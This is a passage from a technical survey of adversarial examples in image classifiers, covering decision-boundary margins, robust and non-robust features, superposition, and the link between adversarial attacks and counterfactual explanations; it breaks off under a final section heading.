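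Later work has shown that improving either fairness or robustness can harm the other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes research in which attempts to make a model fairer moved training examples closer to the boundary on average. It also reports that adversarial training can widen performance differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to audit these differences without running attacks or retraining the network.

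### Margins along chosen directions

The nearest boundary point gives the margin in only one direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions and measured the distance to the boundary within each set. They expected short distances only in sets where the network uses a feature of the data to tell the classes apart.

They first built data for which they knew the answer. Each input had 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along just one direction, and the other 99 contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers reached 100% accuracy on new data. The table gives the network's margins for 1,000 inputs.

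| Directions the search may use | Median margin | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 1.74–3.22 |
| All 99 others | 12.36 | 4.85–31.60 |
| Three random directions | 27.90 | 17.21–80.61 |
| Three random directions at right angles to the informative one | 102.0 | 30.68–229.5 |

The margin was about five times larger when the search could not use the informative direction. In the last two rows, the median falls from 102 to 28 because three random directions usually overlap a little with the informative one. Measurements along random directions can therefore hide the difference between the directions a network uses and those it does not.

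For photographs, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform. It represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were much more even across frequencies.

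To test whether this pattern came from the design of the networks, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The match wasn't perfect, but the shift is good evidence that the data largely determine where the small margins occur.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had large margins at those frequencies, and its accuracy on ordinary images was only about three percentage points lower than the original network's. The original network had come to depend on fine detail and classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. A few extra passes of training on filtered images removed this dependence.

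A small margin along a direction is therefore evidence that the network uses that direction, but a large margin doesn't prove that the direction contains no useful information. In another artificial data set, one direction always separated the classes with a straight boundary, and a second separated them with a more complicated alternating pattern. When the gap between the classes along the simple direction was small, the network almost ignored that direction and used the alternating pattern. As the gap grew, the network switched abruptly to the simple direction, although its accuracy was already 100% before the switch.

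In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used the attack to choose the directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the closest boundary point, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. Their attack minimises a penalty weight times the perturbation's length plus the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

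The distance grew slowly as more directions were added, with most of the growth over the first few. An image is therefore close to the boundary across a large region of directions, not just at one weak spot. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than test accuracy or the choice between two ResNet designs did.

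These distances probably understate how far away the boundary is along a typical mixture, because Paiton and colleagues left out every random direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. They kept at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one, so the omissions could also affect the comparison between the two networks.

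### Do larger margins predict better accuracy?

For some older classifiers, such as support vector machines, theory links a large margin to good accuracy on new data. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) tested this link for neural networks in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. They used 550 networks from a 2020 competition, divided into eight sets. The networks in each set had learned the same training data almost perfectly but differed in test accuracy.

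For each network, they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then ranked the networks by average margin and by test accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.24 means that about 62% of pairs are in the same order, while a random ranking would average 0.

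Ordinary input margins predicted accuracy poorly. A one-step linear estimate of the margin had an average correlation of 0.24, and the estimate from DeepFool, which locates the boundary more accurately, had a correlation of only 0.09. Imprecise measurement therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, so the Carlini and Wagner attack probably wouldn't do much better.

Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction irrelevant to real images. They therefore used principal component analysis to find the three to eight patterns that account for most of the variation in the training images, and searched only along those. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the logit margin is 1 and its gradient is (3, 4), the ordinary L2 margin is 0.2. If the images varied only in the first pixel, the constrained margin would be 1/3.

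| Training data | Ordinary margin | Constrained margin | Margin in first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
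| CIFAR-10 with augmented data | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, the correlation declined and eventually became negative when Mouton and colleagues used patterns that accounted for less of the variation, which supports their explanation. This result is also compatible with the small margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found in informative directions, because they compared directions within one network, while Mouton and colleagues compared different networks along the same directions. A good network may use the main patterns in the data and still have a boundary further away along them than a worse network's.

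The constrained margin did worse than the ordinary margin on one of the CINIC-10 sets, and the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks of different depths. The results are correlations, so they don't show that increasing a network's constrained margin would make it more accurate. A longer study, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), likewise concludes that ordinary input margins are not a reliable predictor.

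### When a large margin is a fault

A margin can be too large. If a few strokes turn a 3 into a 5, a good classifier's boundary should lie between the two images. A network that still classifies the altered image as a 3 is insensitive to a change in the digit itself.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how extreme this insensitivity can be. They built a network that can run backwards, from its final values to an image. Some of those values are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They took the logits from one image and the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, this network made about as many errors as the standard ResNet-18. A gradient search produced images of this kind for ResNet-152,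 which cannot run backwards.

The network can still have small margins in other directions, and these images may be far from the original. The stronger test is whether a change that matters fits within the distance a defence treats as safe.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues ran that test on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within a set limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

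At an L∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand-made changes on 88%. The researchers gave the same images to a network proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change within that budget. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, including most of those that people read as a different digit. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that no change within the budget alters the true label.

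Adversarial training made this fault worse. Among successful alterations at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label as people on 33%, while a network trained to resist perturbations of that size did so on none. Agreement fell as the training budget grew, and the decline began well below 0.3. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

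Such networks can score well on MNIST because its digits are centred and tidy, and the test set rarely contains images that would expose the fault. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in photographs. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network whose answer stays the same under every change of that size must give the pineapple picture the same label as the goldfinch picture, while one with a smaller margin may change its answer because of noise.

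A distance that always matched human judgement would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the closest known example.

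## Experiments on what the perturbations contain

A tiny perturbation may change a network's answer because the network has an accidental flaw near that image, or because the perturbation contains a real pattern of the new class that people don't notice. The size of the perturbation doesn't show which explanation is right.

Carlini and Wagner tested whether their attacks would leave visible traces of the target class on a blank image. The attacks made an MNIST network classify an all-black image as each digit without drawing anything recognisable. JSMA had produced some recognisable digits, so it had probably changed the image more than was necessary. They also tested an all-white image. Two targets needed no change, because the network already classified the black image as a 1 and the white image as an 8.

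The network therefore doesn't need anything that looks like a digit. But people were the only judges in this test, and a pattern that means nothing to a person could still reliably indicate a class.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used a second network as the judge. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

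- a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive;
- it is robust if the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all perturbations within the budget, is also positive;
- it is non-robust if it is useful but not robust.

Suppose one measurement of an image averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow a normal distribution, the sign of either measurement identifies the animal correctly 84% of the time. A perturbation of 0.5 can lower the average cat's first measurement to 0.5, which still indicates a cat, but it can lower the second to −0.4, which indicates a dog, so only the first measurement is robust to perturbations of this size.

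If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate linear classifier gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first, because its values are ten times smaller. This classifier is right 92% of the time, but the average cat lies 0.2 from the decision boundary. Ignoring the second measurement would increase that distance to 1 and reduce accuracy to 84%. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the fragile classifier. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model of this kind and show that adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to measurements like the second.

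### Training a network on the wrong labels

If perturbations contain non-robust features of the new class, another network should be able to learn the class from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image so that the network assigns it to the target class.
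4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch, using only these perturbed and relabelled images.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Under the next-class rule, for example, a slightly altered photograph of a cat gets the label "deer". A person would say every label in this training set is wrong.

For step 3, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD rather than one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks. On CIFAR-10 they ran it for 100 steps with an L2 budget of 0.5, a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

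| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the most striking result. In that training set, images that look like cats are always labeled "deer", so a network that learned from shapes would call an ordinary cat a deer. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the test images. It was correct far more often, which means it had learned mostly from the perturbations.

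Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed for an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations rarely fool. A new network trained on those images classified 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. The perturbations contained no strong pattern of the target class, so the new network learned from the shapes in the images.

Scores on Restricted ImageNet should be judged against a higher baseline than those on CIFAR-10. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if every class has the same number of test images. The relabelled training set did not favour always predicting "dog", but the 64.4% score is only about 6 points above that baseline.

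### Removing the non-robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set that contained only robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another at random and altered it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same activations for both. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Features that this network did not use should no longer predict the label, because they came from the randomly chosen image. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with a normally trained network.

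They then trained new networks on both sets without any adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images matched with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
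| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing the training data alone made a network more robust, so ordinary training methods don't make a network fragile on every data set. But it was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network. To check that its 48% accuracy under attack was not the result of a weak attack, Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 loss. Accuracy levelled off at about 48% with both.

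Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They measured 18.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%, and about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4 brightness levels. They conclude that features extracted in this way are not really robust. The two groups' measurements barely conflict, and they disagree mostly about whether classifying a fifth of the test images correctly under attack is enough to call the features robust.

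### An explanation of transfer

Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds one of these shared features should fool both. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of a data set.

If this explanation is correct, network designs that are better at learning the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should also be easier to fool with examples made for a ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the relabelled images, with the next class as the label. Adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that scored higher on ordinary test images. Five designs are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transfer only if the second network chose the intended wrong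 class.

If this link between learning and transfer is general, the results of the relabelling experiment should depend on the attack used. A new network would probably learn less from Carlini and Wagner examples made with κ = 0 than from those made with a high κ, which transfer better.

### Could something else have taught the new network?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the attack can make robust features predictive of the labels in the training set with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to this feature. The attack then adds 0.1 to every image labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 from every image labelled "dog", so the feature now predicts the label slightly. This can't happen if the labels are always swapped, because a cat labelled "dog" still has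 a value of at least 0.9, which indicates a cat.

To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with next-class targets, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but this appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The leak looks larger when compared with the CIFAR-10 result of 63.3%. The next-class result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

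Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained only on those images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits. A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

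According to Wallace, the labels pass on what the first network has learned, much as soft labels do in distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this explanation but say it supports their view, because the new network can do well on ordinary images only if what it learns from the first network is useful on them. For instance, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will mislabel a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network trained on such mistakes can learn the real association between green backgrounds and frogs.

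The reply is persuasive on the main point, because a purely accidental flaw would not help a second network classify new photographs. But Wallace's result shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of imperceptible patterns, because a cat that a half-trained network mistakes for a dog may visibly resemble a dog. This objection applies less to the next-class experiment, where the target class had nothing to do with how an image looked.

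### Adversarial examples that teach nothing about the target class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples without useful features. PGD moves an image in whatever direction favours the target class, so it may well add real features of that class. Nakkiran changed the loss to prevent this:

minimise J(x + δ, t) for the attacked network + the average of J(x + δ, y) over ten other networks.

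The first term favours perturbations that make the attacked network predict the target class t. The second favours perturbations that leave the ten other networks confident in the correct class y. Nakkiran trained all eleven as ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then repeated the relabelling experiment with the class after y as the target.

| Result | PGD, L∞ | New attack, L∞ | PGD, L2 | New attack, L2 |
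|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer to a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Relabelling: new network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Relabelling: new network gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack almost always fooled the network it was aimed at, but its examples rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the target class. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

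The perturbations may still contain useful patterns, because the second term in the loss strengthens the evidence for the original class and so may add non-robust features of that class. The experiment shows only that an attack can succeed without adding features of the target class that other networks recognise.

Nakkiran also built a data set on which the vulnerability clearly comes from training. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes and withstand very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, wrong labels included, changed its prediction on almost every test image after an L∞ perturbation of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. To fit a white image labelled "black" among many similar ones labelled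 "white", the network has to change its prediction over a very short distance.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs would not eliminate them all. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that the two properties are linked.

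They also argued that the features PGD adds can't be a minor side effect, because their new network had learned mainly from the perturbations rather than from the visible shapes. Nakkiran's own PGD runs make this less certain, because with L∞ perturbations the new network followed the shapes more often than the perturbations (40.4% against 23.7%). Whether a network learns more from the shapes or the perturbations therefore depends on the attack and its settings.

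Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can invent a fragile function that gives the same values on all real images, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad, but such an invented feature could not have produced their next-class result. The attack would alter only the feature's fragile part, and the new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label.

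*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use features of the data from those that do not. It calls the second kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

### Do other ways of training use the same features?

All these networks learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They trained some networks by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same image, and others to fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal outputs.

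They used the training sets built by matching a network's internal responses, not the relabelled images. For each of four training methods, including ordinary supervised training, they divided the accuracy it reached with these sets by the accuracy it reached with the original CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. When they extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network instead, contrastive training on them gave 60% accuracy and supervised training only 19%.

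Similarly, adversarial examples transferred easily between three different network designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method.

Their test puts non-robust features at a disadvantage, however. Each image in the non-robust set shows an unrelated picture with a faint pattern added, and only the label connects the pattern to a class. A method that trains without labels therefore has little to gain from learning the pattern. A network trained to fill in hidden patches, for instance, is rewarded for getting the clearly visible content right. The pattern could be a real regularity in photographs and still be almost useless to such a method.

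The transfer result also depends partly on the attack. Examples made with the full contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. Examples made with a simpler loss, which only pushed the network's internal response away from its original value, reduced accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the separation between methods isn't absolute.

### Superposition

Another explanation starts with how a network stores features. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where the presence of one feature slightly changes how strongly the network detects others. Interference does little harm on ordinary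 data if only a few features are present at a time.

A small example shows how an attack can exploit it. Suppose a network must pick the largest of four numbers but has only two dimensions to store them in. It can store x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, using these as the logits for classes 1 and 2 and their negatives as the logits for classes 3 and 4. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the first two logits are 0.5 and 0.3, so the network correctly picks class 1.

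The smallest L2 perturbation that makes those logits equal is (−0.05, 0.05, 0.05, −0.05), which has length 0.1. It changes the input to (0.55, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05). The first number is still clearly the largest, but both logits are 0.4, and a slightly longer perturbation makes the network output 2. A network with four dimensions could use the numbers themselves as logits. The smallest perturbation that reaches its boundary would have length 0.141 and would make the first two numbers themselves equal.

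*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input more than tripled. This vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers had to calculate the attacks from the weights because gradient attacks failed when most ReLUs were inactive, which is another case of gradient masking. They were reluctant to say how far the result applied to real networks.

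Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, but dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

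In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and it halved the average interference in the networks compared in detail. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

### Interference and transfer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task much like the four-number example. The network receives several pieces of evidence for each class, compresses them and names the class with the most evidence. The correct answer is always known, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

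For a linear network of this kind, the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and v is the direction from which the network reads each class. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula is just the gradient of the logit margin, and PGD follows the gradient of a closely related loss, so the two should agree whether or not the features overlap.

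Removing the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robustness fell steadily. When they forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

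Their most informative results concern whether attacks transfer from one network to another. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the pieces of evidence were independent, the networks arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to occur together, the networks arranged the class directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. In this account, attacks transfer because the data determine which features overlap, and two networks can share a weakness without sharing a fragile feature.

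### Superposition in image classifiers

Evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows all their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few directions in a large learned set. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed outputs more accurately for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation.

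Adversarial training may make the network discard non-robust features, leaving fewer features to rebuild. That would improve the result even if the attacks had never exploited interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also says that untested confounds limit what this measurement reveals about interference.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the directions that the autoencoder used for each image. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for PGD examples. They expected such a rise if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but the average for fast gradient sign examples was only 128.

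Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. They compared each attack's effect on the logits of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the correlation at two dimensions is unavoidable, because ten logits computed from two dimensions can hardly change independently. The two-dimensional network was also only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one.

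Without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer dimensions. According to the survey, however, adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the narrow layer changed. Interference therefore seems to influence which perturbation works, but these networks were fragile whether they had much interference or little.

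*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the link as a hypothesis and derives from it the prediction that adversarial training should reduce superposition. To test this in real networks, it proposes a measure also based on sparse autoencoders. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studied the mechanism in small networks. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the features they dropped had more interference on average. The features they kept tended to form opposite pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis had observed a dip in vulnerability.

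### Where the accounts conflict

Ilyas and colleagues locate the weakness in the data and in the choice of distance. A feature is fragile if a small change to the image can reverse it, whatever network uses it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. (Both accounts rely on the near-linearity of the logits to explain how many small changes add up.)

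These examples show that neither cause is necessary. The classifier that separates cats from dogs with two measurements is fragile without any superposition. The network that compares four numbers is fragile even though its task has no weakness. A network with four dimensions does the same task and has no adversarial examples. With Nakkiran's black and white images, fitting wrong labels is enough to make a network fragile, without either cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, which is easier to defend than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it may be the main cause.

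The accounts can also describe the same perturbation. In the four-number example, half of the perturbation lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2. A second network could learn something true about class 2 from that half, as in the relabelling experiment. The other half changes x₃ and x₄, which matter only because of how this network stores them. An attack could use that half alone, but the perturbation would be (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), with a length of 0.141 instead of 0.1, and it would not fool a network that stored the numbers separately. Nakkiran's examples behave the same way, although this doesn't prove they exploit interference.

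If a real image classifier had room to store every feature separately, most adversarial examples should disappear if superposition is their main cause, but should remain if the main cause is non-robust features, because those features would still be useful. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition directly in a real network. Adversarial training can't replace that experiment, because it discourages the use of non-robust features and can reduce interference at the same time.

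## Using the nearest misclassified input as an explanation

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision by naming the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan.

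Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing to understand the model's inner workings. Research on adversarial examples had already produced methods for finding such counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues described DeepFool's smallest perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

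### The two objectives side by side

Wachter and colleagues look for an input x′ that solves

minimise λ(s(x′) − s\*)² + d(x, x′),

where s(x′) is the model's score, s\* is the desired score and d is a distance. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack solves

minimise c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

| Part | Counterfactual explanation | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the answer | squared gap between the score and the desired score | logit margin, constant once the target class leads by κ |
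| Staying close | total change, with each feature divided by its typical variation | squared Euclidean length |
| Balancing the two | raise λ until the score is close enough | search for the smallest c that works |
| Valid inputs | cap each feature, and try both values of a yes-or-no feature | tanh change of variables |
| Search | Adam from several random starts | Adam, with random starts optional |

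The typical variation is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. If this is €10,000 for salaries and 1 for outstanding loans, the change in the example has a size of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Minimising this measure, like minimising L1 distance, tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to state.

Minimizing the squared gap together with the distance never quite brings the input to the boundary. In the earlier two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.2 away, and minimizing squared L2 distance plus λ times the squared gap gives a change of length 5λ/(1 + 25λ). This length is 0.192 at λ = 1 and 0.1992 at λ = 10. The L2 attack does reach the boundary, at c = 0.08.

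### When the two solutions coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two methods on a linear model with two classes. They used squared L2 distance for both and moved λ to the distance term, so a small λ now means that distance matters little. If w is the gradient of the score and m is the gap to the desired score, the solutions are

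counterfactual: δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

attack: δ = c · w, up to the boundary.

Both changes point along w, so they are equal when c = m/(λ + ‖w‖₂²). The counterfactual reaches the desired score only in the limit as λ approaches 0. The paper instead recommends λ = ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1), but its derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. If w has length 2, the recommended value moves the counterfactual only three quarters of the way to the boundary.

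Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two solutions:

‖(m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖₂²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The bound can be extremely loose. With a w of length 2, m = 1, c = 0.25 and λ = 0.01, the solutions are about 0.001 apart, but the bound allows almost 200. It held in every test on three data sets, which therefore says little about how similar the solutions were.

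Their direct comparisons are better evidence. For each method, they ranked the features by how much the method changed them, then correlated the rankings. The table gives average correlations for small neural networks trained on two data sets, one for predicting income and one, COMPAS, for deciding whether to release defendants on bail.

| Counterfactual method | Carlini and Wagner, income | Natural adversarial examples, income | Carlini and Wagner, COMPAS | Natural adversarial examples, COMPAS |
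|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack both search the compressed space of a generative model, so their results resemble the training data. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and can change every feature. In these tests, how a method restricted its search mattered more than whether its designers called the result an explanation or an attack. But the researchers let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age and race, which removed an important practical difference from attacks.

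### Explaining a decision by what is missing

A doctor may diagnose flu in a patient with a cough and a fever partly because the patient has no chills, which would suggest pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such absent features pertinent negatives. They adapted the elastic-net attack, EAD, to find them:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

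The first three terms come from EAD. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the last term penalises changes that make the image unlike the training data. The search can only add features, which on MNIST means brightening pixels, whereas EAD can also darken them. For one image of a 3, the search added a short horizontal line at the top, which changed the network's answer to 5. The original answer therefore depended on that line being absent.

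A companion search finds pertinent positives, a small part of the input that is enough on its own to get the original answer.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained a network that rated invoices as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of goods. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. An expert agreed that a listed vendor's invoice would have been blocked.

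For 45 invoices, experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. The better of two established methods for highlighting important features scored 88.2% on the positives, a difference of about one invoice. Neither method finds pertinent negatives, so the 94.7% can't be compared with them.

### Changes that nobody could make

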